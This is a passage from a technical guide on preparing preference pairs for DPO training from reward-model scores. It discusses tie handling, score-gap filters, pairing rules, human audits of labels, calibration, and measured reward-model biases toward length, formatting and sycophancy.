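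*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* uses a prompt's average reward score to measure how difficult the prompt is for the policy, and finds that different reward models rank prompts somewhat similarly by this measure.

### Why low precision produces ties

In 444 of the 3,854 prompts (11.52 percent), at least two responses had exactly the same score. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to bfloat16, the 16-bit number format in which they ran the reward model. The format saves memory by keeping only seven bits for the fractional part of a number, which divides the range between one power of two and the next into 128 steps. The steps therefore widen as scores grow:

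| Score between | Step size |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.0078 |
| 8 and 16 | 0.0625 |
| 16 and 32 | 0.125 |
| 32 and 64 | 0.25 |

Suppose two responses would score 17.04 and 16.97 at full precision. The available values near 17 include 16.875, 17.0 and 17.125, so both scores round to 17.0. Scores of 1.04 and 0.97 differ by the same amount but stay distinct. The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, as the opening section explained, but it affects rounding. A model whose scores cluster around 17 loses more detail than one whose scores cluster around 0.

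Saving the scores in a 32-bit format afterwards doesn't recover the lost detail. Computing the final layer in 32 bits prevents the last rounding step, but the rest of the network still rounds its intermediate results. Running the whole model in 32 bits avoids that rounding too, but uses roughly twice the memory.

Some ties occur because the responses are identical, not because their scores were rounded. If two models both answer "Paris" to the same prompt, their responses will get the same score at any precision. Comparing the text of tied responses identifies these cases.

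Ties make preference labels arbitrary when the tied responses are paired with each other. A tie between candidates for the chosen response is harmless, since either will do. *BEACON* drops a prompt only if all 16 scores are identical. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which scores responses with a language model, breaks ties at random and filters out near-duplicates, which are responses with almost the same wording. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge scores four responses per prompt in whole numbers from 1 to 10. If several share the top score, the developers use a fixed random seed to pick one as chosen. They keep up to two of those tied for the lowest score as rejected.

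### Filtering by score gap

Haldar and colleagues kept a prompt only if every gap between neighbouring scores was at least 0.5. This left 2,279 prompts, or 59 percent. Of the 1,575 they discarded, 444 had tied scores and the other 1,131 had at least one gap smaller than 0.5.

Scores of 24, 19, 18.7, 12 and 3 would fail this test because the second and third differ by only 0.3, even though the best and worst differ by 21. A developer who needs only one pair per prompt has no reason to discard such a prompt. Haldar and colleagues would have lost fewer than 5 percent of prompts if they had applied the same threshold to the gap between the best and worst scores, which was at least 4.88 for 95 percent of prompts.

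The strict filter also changed the mix of tasks. It kept 343 of the 500 prompts sampled from FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, but only 517 of the 1,200 from FLAN, a collection of language-processing tasks. A small part of the loss comes from the 146 prompts that never had a complete set of responses. Many FLAN tasks have short answers, so several models may have given the same answer, though Haldar and colleagues don't test this explanation. They also filtered the test set, so their ranking results describe only prompts on which the reward model separated all five responses.

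Other projects filter pairs instead of rankings. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* also requires a gap of 0.5, but between the best and worst response and on a different evaluator's scale. For its helpfulness data, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* requires a gap of at least 2 and a top score above 6. The top-score condition excludes prompts where even the best response is mediocre. It suits a judge with a fixed 1-to-10 scale, but with a Bradley-Terry reward model it would partly select prompts that happen to have a high offset. The LLM-jp developers also drop pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit length bias.

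A gap filter removes pairs whose reward scores are close, but it keeps pairs that the reward model misranks by a wide margin. Finding those requires an independent check on the labels, which the next section covers.

### Rankings or pairs?

A ranking of five responses contains ten pairs, and DPO can train on all of them. Alternatively, training can use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating the order as a series of choices, first the best of five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on. Haldar and colleagues compared the two approaches over the same number of training steps, measuring how closely each policy's ordering of the responses matched the reward model's. Training on full rankings gave a slightly higher rank correlation at all three model sizes: 0.113 against 0.100 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.047 against 0.042 at 1.5 billion, and 0.453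 against 0.448 at 7 billion.

These differences are small, and they measure agreement with the labels rather than writing quality. A separate test used a language-model judge to compare the policies' generated text, but it left out pairwise DPO. Haldar and colleagues' own ranking objective did better on both tests. For standard DPO, though, these results give little reason to discard 41 percent of the prompts to get clean rankings.

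### Three pairing rules on one set of scores

Suppose a policy answers a prompt 20 times, and the rounded scores are 1, 4, four 9s, four 10s, six 11s, two 12s, 13 and 16. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. The response scoring 1 breaks off after a few words, the one scoring 4 contains a serious error, and the rest are ordinary answers of varying quality. The three rules below all choose the response scoring 16 but reject different ones.

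| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Best against random | 16 | any of the other 19 (average 9.7) | 6.3 on average |
| Best against two standard deviations below the mean | 16 | 4 | 12 |

Pairing the best response with the worst teaches the policy to avoid the broken response, which it rarely writes anyway. Pairing the best with a random response contrasts a very good answer with an ordinary one 17 times out of 19. The third rule rejects the response whose score is nearest to 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, which gives a clear contrast without using the most extreme failure.

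Ordinary DPO does not use the size of the reward gap between the two responses, so the pairing rule affects training only through the responses it selects. If the developer instead trains the policy to match the reward gaps, the rule also changes the numerical targets.

### When more samples make the pairs worse

Xiao and colleagues tested how the effect of these rules changes as the number of samples grows. They used four starting models, two based on Llama-3-8B and two on Mistral-7B, and generated up to 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. They scored the responses with ArmoRM and trained the policies with DPO. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language-model judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline's. The win rates below are corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

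When the highest-scoring response was paired with the lowest-scoring one, taking more samples soon stopped helping, even though it should produce a better chosen response. The win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 45.2 percent with 5 samples to 46.9 percent with 20, then fell to 43.0 percent with 60 and 42.0 percent with 400.

To find the cause, Xiao and colleagues picked out seven of each prompt's 200 responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs. They trained a separate policy on each kind of pair, 84 policies across the four models. All of them did at least as well as their starting models, and pairing two standard deviations above the mean with two below it gave the best result in most cases. They then repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct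 with 400 samples per prompt:

| Rejected response | Win rate when the highest-scoring response is chosen | Win rate when the response two standard deviations above the mean is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
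| Two standard deviations above | 28.4 | – |

Xiao and colleagues' table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean is crucial. When the highest-scoring response is chosen, rejecting an average response instead lowers performance by less than a point, which is too small a difference to rely on when the table gives only one figure for each pairing. The large losses come from rejecting either the lowest-scoring response or one nearly as good as the chosen one.

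They also tried rejecting responses three and four standard deviations below the mean, with 200 samples, and the results were about as poor as when they rejected the lowest-scoring response. This is expected, because the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is usually about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the response nearest to either target would usually have been the lowest-scoring one.

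They attribute the failure of best-against-worst pairs to overfitting. Of the six kinds of pair whose training loss they plotted, this one reached the lowest loss, yet its win rate was worse than that of pairs with a less extreme rejected response. The policy evidently learned to tell the two responses apart without learning much about writing better ones. They also argue theoretically that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of samples until the DPO loss saturates. But this argument substitutes the reward model's scores for the policy's implicit rewards, so it only works if pairs with wide score gaps are also easy for the policy to separate.

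Estimating a standard deviation for every prompt takes many samples. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random samples and choosing the highest-scoring of all the samples. They describe the lowest of five as a proxy for two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed scores it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below, but the difference hardly matters because the results in the middle of the table vary little. Pairing the best response with the worst is also fairly safe with five samples, because the worst of five is seldom extreme.

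With this shortcut, win rates rose for all four models as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in one model between 100 and 200. With a Skywork reward model in place of ArmoRM, the win rate rose and then levelled off. At 400 samples, pairing the highest-scoring response with one scoring two standard deviations below the mean gave a win rate of 49.1 percent. With five samples, Xiao and colleagues' own baseline reached 45.2 percent, and Meng and colleagues had reported 48.2 percent for DPO. The improvement is therefore a modest one to four points for 80 times as many generated responses.

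### How much the rejected response matters

Pan and colleagues examined the chosen and rejected responses separately. For each prompt, they collected responses from public datasets and Mistral models, then used Skywork scores to label five of them best, high, medium, low and worst. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with DPO on different combinations of these responses and averaged the results of three runs for each combination.

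On UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response from low-scoring to best, with the worst response kept as rejected, raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8 to 36.5 percent. Changing the rejected response from high-scoring to worst, with the best response kept as chosen, raised the win rate only from 33.6 to 36.5 percent, even though the rejected response's average score moved by 5.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the chosen one. The chosen response also made more difference on Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset.

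Pairs with better chosen responses usually have wider score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. To test the effect of the gap alone, Pan and colleagues also kept the chosen responses fixed and swapped the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another dataset raised it by 0.8 points. Raising the chosen responses' average score by about 2.2 while keeping the gap near 3.5 raised the win rate by 8.7 points. A stricter gap filter therefore probably adds little once a pair has a clear winner.

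The effect is largest on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points there but only 1.1 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Because the experiment defines quality by Skywork score, part of the AlpacaEval gain may come from preferences shared by the reward model and the judge.

Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the asymmetry. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

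π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_l cancels π_ref and the policy reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues infer that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become. The limit is looser at the more usual β of 0.1, where the exponent is 10 and the policy concentrates on the responses most over-represented among the chosen ones. In a related experiment, Pan and colleagues generated the rejected responses from the policy as it trained, and the results were close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone (37.6 against 35.8 percent on UltraFeedback).

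Xiao and colleagues gained seven points by changing only the rejected response. Their result seems to contradict these findings mostly because the two studies tested different ranges. Pan and colleagues' worst response was the worst of five from a mixture of sources, whereas Xiao and colleagues' was the worst of hundreds from one policy. The studies agree within the range they both cover. In the 400-sample table, moving the rejected response from the mean to two standard deviations below it changes the win rate by only 0.9 points when the highest-scoring response is chosen. Pan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best response with the worst performed about as well on several tasks as pairing it with a random one.

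Pan and colleagues say that drawing more samples helps because the chosen response improves, and that the choice of rejected response often matters less. However, Xiao and colleagues' results show that drawing more samples doesn't help when the rejected response also becomes more extreme.

Developers re-scoring an existing dataset may gain more from adding some of the policy's own responses than from refining the pairing rule. Pan and colleagues took 10 percent of their UltraFeedback prompts and sampled eight responses to each from the starting model. They paired the highest-scoring response with the existing chosen one and labeled whichever scored higher as chosen. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 percent, and doing the same for 20 percent of prompts gave no further gain. When the rest of the dataset had weaker chosen responses, replacing 10 percent raised the win rate only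 from 25.8 to 27.7 percent.

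## Checking the labels before training on them

The scores don't show which pairs the reward model has misranked, so estimating how many there are requires a separate check. A few hundred human labels are enough to estimate how often the scores are wrong and on what kinds of pairs, without labelling the whole dataset by hand.

### Auditing a sample by hand

The audit should use the finished pairs, after any filtering, because the policy will train on those. The developer sorts the pairs into bands by score gap and draws the same number at random from each band. Annotators see the prompt and the two responses in random order, without the scores, the stored label or the names of the models that wrote the responses. They pick the better response or declare a tie. Two annotators label each pair independently, so the audit also measures how often they agree.

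Suppose a developer audits 100 pairs from each of four bands and counts how often the first annotator picks the higher-scored response. These figures are invented for illustration:

| Score gap | Share of the dataset (%) | Annotator agrees with the reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 1 to 2 | 30 | 65 |
| 2 to 4 | 20 | 77 |
| Over 4 | 10 | 82 |

With 82 agreements in 100 pairs, the standard error is the square root of 0.82 × 0.18 / 100, or about 3.8 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 74.5 to 89.5 percent. The same calculation for the lowest band gives 45 to 65 percent, so those labels may be no better than chance. The audit is too small to distinguish the top two bands. Halving the width of the intervals would take four times as many pairs.

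An overall figure has to weight each band by its share of the dataset, which gives 65 percent here. The plain average of the four bands, 70 percent, is too high because wide gaps are rarer in the dataset than in the sample.

### How often people agree with each other

No reward model can match every human label, because people disagree. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) says that UltraFeedback's creators reported human agreement of only 59 to 68 percent. The paper doesn't specify whether those figures compare people with each other or with GPT-4, which scored the dataset. Agreement also depends on the prompts and instructions, so agreement with the second annotator in the developer's own audit is a better ceiling for the reward model than a published figure.

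The ceiling on a model's agreement with a single annotator can be somewhat higher than the rate at which two annotators agree. Suppose each annotator independently picks the more popular response 80 percent of the time. Two annotators then agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of pairs, while a model that always picks the more popular response agrees with a single annotator on 80 percent. Two annotators would also agree on 68 percent of pairs if people were unanimous on 36 percent and evenly split on the rest, but then no model could do better than 68 percent. An agreement rate of 68 percent therefore puts the ceiling between 68 and 80 percent. More votes per pair would narrow this range.

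### Testing calibration

A reward model can rank responses well even if its score gaps imply too much certainty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(score gap) is the probability that a single rater prefers the higher-scored response. The scores are calibrated if, among pairs with similar predicted probabilities, the prediction matches the share of individual votes for the higher-scored response. Majority votes are the wrong comparison because the majority of many raters is more predictable than a single rater.

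A developer with real data would average σ over the pairs in each band. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every pair in a band has the same gap:

| Score gap | Predicted agreement, σ(gap) (%) | Observed agreement (%) | Predicted after multiplying gaps by 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 | 55 | 55 |
| 1.5 | 82 | 65 | 65 |
| 3 | 95 | 77 | 77 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 82 | 92 |

The raw scores are overconfident in every band. Multiplying all the gaps by 0.4 corrects the first three bands, so the scores there were off only in scale. The developer can find the multiplier by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss on half of the audited votes, then check it on the other half. The multiplier is also a reasonable first guess for the target scale, which a later section covers.

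No single multiplier fits the last band as well. The reward model may make some large mistakes, or the annotators may have been careless or the pairs contentious. The second annotator's labels help to distinguish the first explanation from the other two. If the two annotators agree on 97 percent of pairs in this band, the reward model's mistakes explain the poor fit. If they agree on only 70 percent, 82 percent may be about as high as any model could score. Large mistakes matter most when the policy is trained to match the gaps, because the most badly misjudged pairs then get some of the largest targets.

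The implausibly wide score gaps in the dataset of Haldar and colleagues suggest that real reward models can be overconfident too.

### Re-scoring five public datasets

Many datasets already have preference labels, and comparing them with a reward model's scores takes no human time. Djuhera and colleagues scored the chosen and rejected responses in five public DPO datasets with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and counted the pairs in which the rejected response scored higher.

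FsfairX contradicted 20 to 30 percent of the stored labels in four of the datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. This is not an error rate for the labels. A reward model that is right three times out of four would contradict a quarter of the labels in a perfect dataset. The labels also mean different things in different datasets:

- **UltraFeedback:** GPT-4 scored the responses, sometimes giving both the same score, in which case the choice between them was arbitrary. The comparison here is between a reward model and a language-model judge.
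- **HelpSteer:** People rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Djuhera and colleagues made the preference labels themselves from the mean rating, so FsfairX may be contradicting the averaging and not the people. A mean that includes verbosity can favour the longer response even if raters found it less helpful.
- **Code-Preference-Pairs:** FsfairX contradicted fewer labels here. The rejected responses contain deliberately inserted bugs, and Djuhera and colleagues suggest that such errors are easy to spot. However, the chosen versions also contain explanatory comments, so a reward model could pick the right response without noticing the bug.

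Djuhera and colleagues describe FsfairX as independent, but its training data included UltraFeedback, and TuluDPO contains UltraFeedback pairs too. A reward model not trained on those labels would probably contradict more of them.

As a check, Djuhera and colleagues also scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a Skywork reward model. The distributions of score gaps had similar shapes, though Skywork produced more large gaps both for and against the chosen response. They conclude that the choice of reward model doesn't fundamentally change the outcome. The histograms can't establish this, because they don't show whether the two models disagree with the labels on the same pairs. If each model disagreed with 25 percent of the labels, the pairs where both disagreed could make up anywhere from 0 to 25 percent of the dataset. Djuhera and colleagues don't report this overlap or train on data filtered with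 Skywork's scores.

They did test what happens when training leaves out the pairs that FsfairX contradicts. The policies were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both fine-tuned on the same instruction data, and the scores are averages over 14 benchmarks:

| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, contradicted pairs dropped | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, contradicted pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
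| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

All ten averages rose, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though the policies trained on less data. With one figure per run, we can't tell whether a particular gain is real, but all ten are unlikely to have risen by chance.

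On the newer HelpSteer3 dataset, dropping the contradicted pairs raised the averages by 0.7 and 0.4 points, while keeping only the 40 percent of pairs with the widest gaps lowered them by 1.1 and 0.7. The direction of the gap therefore seems to matter more than its size, although the stricter filter may also have removed more data. A similar comparison on the main datasets is hard to trust because it seems to contain a copying error. One gap-filtered mixture has the same scores as UltraMix-170k, a different mixture, on every benchmark and for both policies.

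### UltraMix and what its results show

Djuhera and colleagues also combined the five datasets into UltraMix. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt, a difficulty above "very easy" and a chosen response that FsfairX scored above the rejected one. They then removed the pairs whose chosen responses scored lowest, using a stricter cutoff for code, and afterwards removed duplicate prompts. After testing a first version of 170,000 pairs, they added more mathematics, code and instruction-following data.

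The final UltraMix dataset has 190,000 pairs, 30 percent fewer than TuluDPO, and 81 percent of them come from TuluDPO. Training on UltraMix instead of TuluDPO raised the Llama average from 53.96 to 56.04 and the Qwen average from 59.56 to 62.05. UltraMix also gave the best average for six other models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

The check against FsfairX accounts for only part of this. Without it, the mixture scored 52.86 and 58.79, below TuluDPO. With that check as the only filter, it scored even lower, 51.74 and 57.77. The table above shows gains from the same check, but those runs filtered one dataset at a time, whereas this one pooled all five. The pooled Llama run did especially badly on the MATH benchmark, scoring 13.8 against TuluDPO's 22.7, so the mix of tasks may have outweighed any improvement in the labels.

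Better benchmark results don't prove that the remaining labels are more accurate, because dropping pairs also changes which prompts the policy sees, how clearly the responses in each pair differ and how good the chosen responses are. Pan and colleagues used the same reward model to rank responses throughout and found that the quality of the chosen responses can have a large effect by itself. UltraMix selects for that quality with its cutoff on the chosen response's score. A useful control would drop the same number of pairs at random from each task and score band. A human audit of the pairs that FsfairX contradicted would test the labels directly.

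Benchmarks can also miss real differences. Sun and colleagues compared training on prompts from real chatbot conversations with training on synthetic prompts. Training on the real prompts led to a higher gold score on held-out prompts from the same conversations, but results on MT-Bench, a common chat benchmark, varied too much to show a difference.

Sun and colleagues' simulation makes label errors easier to study by treating a 340-billion-parameter reward model as correct by definition. If a weaker reward model labels a pair differently, the weaker model is wrong, and the large model can then score the policy trained on those labels. Sun and colleagues vary reward-model quality, among other factors. This setup removes any doubt about which labels are wrong, but a weaker model's disagreements with a stronger one may not resemble its disagreements with people.

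### Random and systematic errors

Two reward models that each mislabel 20 percent of pairs can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose 73 percent of people prefer the warm reply of the two written to the person panicking about a presentation, which corresponds to a gap of 1. If 20 percent of the labels are flipped at random, the warm reply is marked as chosen in 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 64 percent of cases. With enough similar pairs, DPO would learn a gap of 0.57. More data averages out the randomness in which labels were flipped, so the policy learns the right preference, though a weaker one.

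If the reward model favors blunt replies and marks them as chosen in 70 percent of such pairs, training on more of these pairs strengthens the policy's wrong preference. In an extreme example, Malik and colleagues trained a reward model on flipped labels, and it badly damaged the policy.

A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, apart from small numerical differences, so its errors aren't random like a tired annotator's, and scoring a pair again doesn't help. The errors act like random noise only if they follow no pattern that the policy can learn, unlike errors that depend on a response's length or its use of bullet points.

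The audit can reveal these patterns if the developer records a few features of each pair, such as the task, the models that wrote the responses, and which response is longer or has more formatting. Suppose annotators agree with the reward model on 60 percent of 200 pairs in which the higher-scored response is longer, and on 80 percent of 200 pairs in which it is shorter. The difference is 20 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 29, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The developer should compare pairs with similar score gaps, since agreement also varies with the gap. If they test many features, they should confirm any pattern they find on new pairs.

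### Keeping, flipping, dropping or down-weighting disputed pairs

When the reward model's scores contradict a stored label, the developer has to decide which to trust. The reward model's overall accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose the stored labels are right on 75 percent of pairs, the reward model is right on 80 percent, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 60 percent of pairs and both are wrong on 5 percent. They disagree on the remaining 35 percent, made up of 20 percent of all pairs where the reward model is right and 15 percent where the stored label is right. The reward model is therefore right in only 57 percent of the disagreements.

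| Treatment of disputed pairs | Pairs remaining (%) | Correct labels among them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the stored label | 100 | 75 |
| Flip to the reward model's choice | 100 | 80 |
| Drop the pair | 65 | 92 |

Dropping the pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label makes the remaining labels much cleaner but removes a third of the data. Flipping the labels instead makes sense only when the reward model is right about most of these pairs, which the developer can check by having people label a sample of them. The checks in Skywork-Reward-V2, described earlier, show that one reward model's flips can be far more reliable than another's.

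Disputes are unevenly spread across tasks, so dropping the disputed pairs changes the dataset's mix of tasks, which is easy to miss. The first version of UltraMix had proportionally fewer information-seeking and reasoning prompts than TuluDPO, and both policies did slightly worse on IFEval, a test of instruction following. UltraMix's other filters also contributed to the shift. Counting the dropped pairs by task would show the problem before training.

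Down-weighting keeps disputed pairs but reduces their influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, designed such a method for datasets with several human annotators per pair. It estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers the most likely true preference for each pair, repeating the two steps until the estimates settle. It drops pairs whose most likely outcome is a tie, then weights the DPO loss on the others by

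weight = ½ · (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

Here s is 1 when the annotators who expressed a preference are unanimous and 0 when they are evenly split, taking their reliability into account. The constant λ controls how quickly the weight rises.

With λ set to 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. The weight never falls below one half because s is never negative, so a unanimous pair counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one. This is a mild correction if the split pair's label is close to a guess.

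Soft labels limit disputed pairs more strictly. Sun and colleagues include one such method, cDPO, in their framework. It replaces the DPO loss with

−c · log σ(z) − (1 − c) · log σ(−z)

where z is the implicit reward gap and c is the probability that the label is right. The loss is lowest at z = log(c / (1 − c)). If people side with the reward model in 57 percent of disputes, the developer can flip the disputed labels and set c to 0.57, which gives a target gap of 0.28. At the start of training, such a pair pushes the policy only 14 percent as hard as an ordinary DPO pair, and the push stops once the gap reaches 0.28. Multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by 0.14 would have the same effect at first, but the loss on that pair would keep falling however wide the gap became. A weight changes how quickly the policy learns a doubtful label, while a soft label also limits how strongly it learns it.

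None of these treatments corrects a pair on which the stored label and the reward model are both wrong. Such pairs made up 5 percent of the total in the example above, but there could be many more if both sources are biased towards longer responses.

### When two reward models agree

A developer without human labels may use a second reward model to confirm the first. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right on 80 percent of pairs:

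| Both models wrong on | Models agree on | Correct labels when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of pairs (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 15% of pairs | 90% | 83% |
| 20% of pairs (identical errors) | 100% | 80% |

Very high agreement between two reward models is therefore a warning sign that they make the same errors. Two models that are each 80 percent accurate should agree on only about 68 percent of pairs if their errors are independent. If they agree on 90 percent, the labels they agree on are about 83 percent accurate, only three points better than the labels from one model alone.

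Shared training data is a common cause of shared errors, and the overlap isn't always obvious. FsfairX and the first Skywork-Reward models come from different groups, but ArmoRM labelled most of Skywork's training pairs, and four of ArmoRM's five authors also worked on FsfairX. The models may therefore make the same mistakes, so it is worth checking before treating one model's scores as confirmation of the other's.

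Adding more related models doesn't solve the problem. The method of Huang and colleagues could in principle treat reward models as annotators, but it multiplies their probabilities, which assumes that their errors are independent once the true preference is known. If three of five annotators were closely related reward models, the method could treat their shared mistakes as correct and rate a human who disagrees as unreliable. The safest check is for the human audit to include pairs on which all the reward models agree, because comparing the models with each other can't reveal errors they share.

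## Biases toward length, format and agreement

Two related reward models may agree on a label only because both favor the longer response. Length bias is the best-known surface bias, a preference for some feature of the writing that doesn't make a response better. A slight imbalance in a reward model's training pairs can introduce such a bias, and a policy trained with that reward model can then learn it.

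### From a slight imbalance to a changed policy

In open preference datasets, the chosen response is the longer one 56 to 63 percent of the time (Singhal et al., 2024, cited in *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Some of this imbalance is probably justified, since longer answers often contain more information. But Singhal et al. also found that the scores of reward models trained on such data correlate strongly with length.

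Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for other imbalances in 2,500 pairs from version 0.2 of the Skywork-Reward data. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, it was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. They describe these as human choices, but ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, labelled most of the Skywork pairs, so its bias may account for part of the imbalance.

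To find out what reward models had learned from this data, the researchers built counterfactual pairs, in which the two responses differ mainly in one feature. The five features were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The reward models scored the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and a majority vote decided each pair.

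Four reward models trained on the Skywork data disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of these evaluations. They preferred the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 percent. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5 percent, compared with 20.9 percent for people. Structure caused the least disagreement, because people preferred structured responses about as often as the reward models did. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

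Some of the 39.4 percent is probably noise in the human votes. On length, an average of 71.9 percent of votes matched the majority, excluding ties. A two-to-one split counts as 67 percent, so only about one pair in six could have been unanimous. The reward models' overall bias toward length is therefore clearer than their errors on individual pairs.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured the next two steps, from labels to policy. They had three reward models label five responses to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, paired the best with the worst, and trained Gemma-2-9B-it on the pairs with DPO. The percentages below cover only pairs that differ in the feature, and the policy's responses are to MT-Bench questions:

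| Labelling model | Longer response chosen (%) | Policy's mean length (characters) | Response with more exclamation marks chosen (%) | Policy's exclamation marks per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 1,323 | – | 0.42 |
| GRM (2B) | 54.9 | 1,538 | 67.6 | 0.50 |
| FsfairX | 63.2 | 1,612 | 52.0 | 0.24 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 50.8 | 1,669 | 65.0 | 0.39 |

All three policies wrote longer responses than before. They also used more bold text, which all three sets of labels favored. But the size of the change doesn't closely match the preferences in the labels. INF-ORM chose the longer response barely more than half the time, yet its policy wrote the longest responses. That percentage doesn't measure how much longer the chosen responses were, and DPO often lengthens responses anyway.

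Neither study traces a bias through all four steps. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare training data with reward models but train no policy, while Shinoda and colleagues start from the labels. Both studies include GRM, which was trained on the Skywork data, so their findings plausibly connect. It is still an inference that a mild imbalance in the original choices caused the policy's longer answers.

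### Biases in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a Llama-based model that Malik and colleagues released with RewardBench 2, and a 2023 model built on the older language model DeBERTa. Most of the tests use questions with known answers, so the researchers could change how a response was worded without changing whether it was right. All figures are percentages, except the third column, which is in percentage points:

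| Reward model | Picks a concise correct answer over a wrong one | Picks a verbose correct answer over a wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
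| Malik and colleagues' Llama model | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| DeBERTa model | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |

**Length.** Fein and colleagues took correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, each averaging about 180 words, and had a language model expand the correct ones to about 480. The DeBERTa model did better than chance only when the correct solution was padded. The four newer models did 7.5 to 25 points worse with padding. Fein and colleagues attribute the drop to training data curated against length bias, though the expansion may also have introduced errors that deserved a lower score. On RewardBench 2, which covers a broader set of prompts, the Skywork models' scores still rise with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47.

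**Overconfidence.** Every reward model became less likely to choose a correct answer over an unhedged wrong one when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging ought to improve a wrong answer, but on each of four datasets the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the hedged version at most 10 percent of the time. Training on such labels would teach a policy to sound certain whether or not it is right.

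**Sycophancy.** The researchers added a suggested answer to the user's message and counted only questions the reward model got right without the suggestion. All five models often gave the highest score to a wrong answer when the user had suggested it. The Llama-based Skywork model also gave the highest score to a wrong answer in 11 percent of cases where the user had suggested the right one.

**Answer order.** A reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't favor whichever response comes first in a pair, as a language-model judge can. But the order of options inside the prompt can affect the score. When the options for mathematics questions were listed in a sentence, the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On the other three datasets, the difference was at most 3.1 points.

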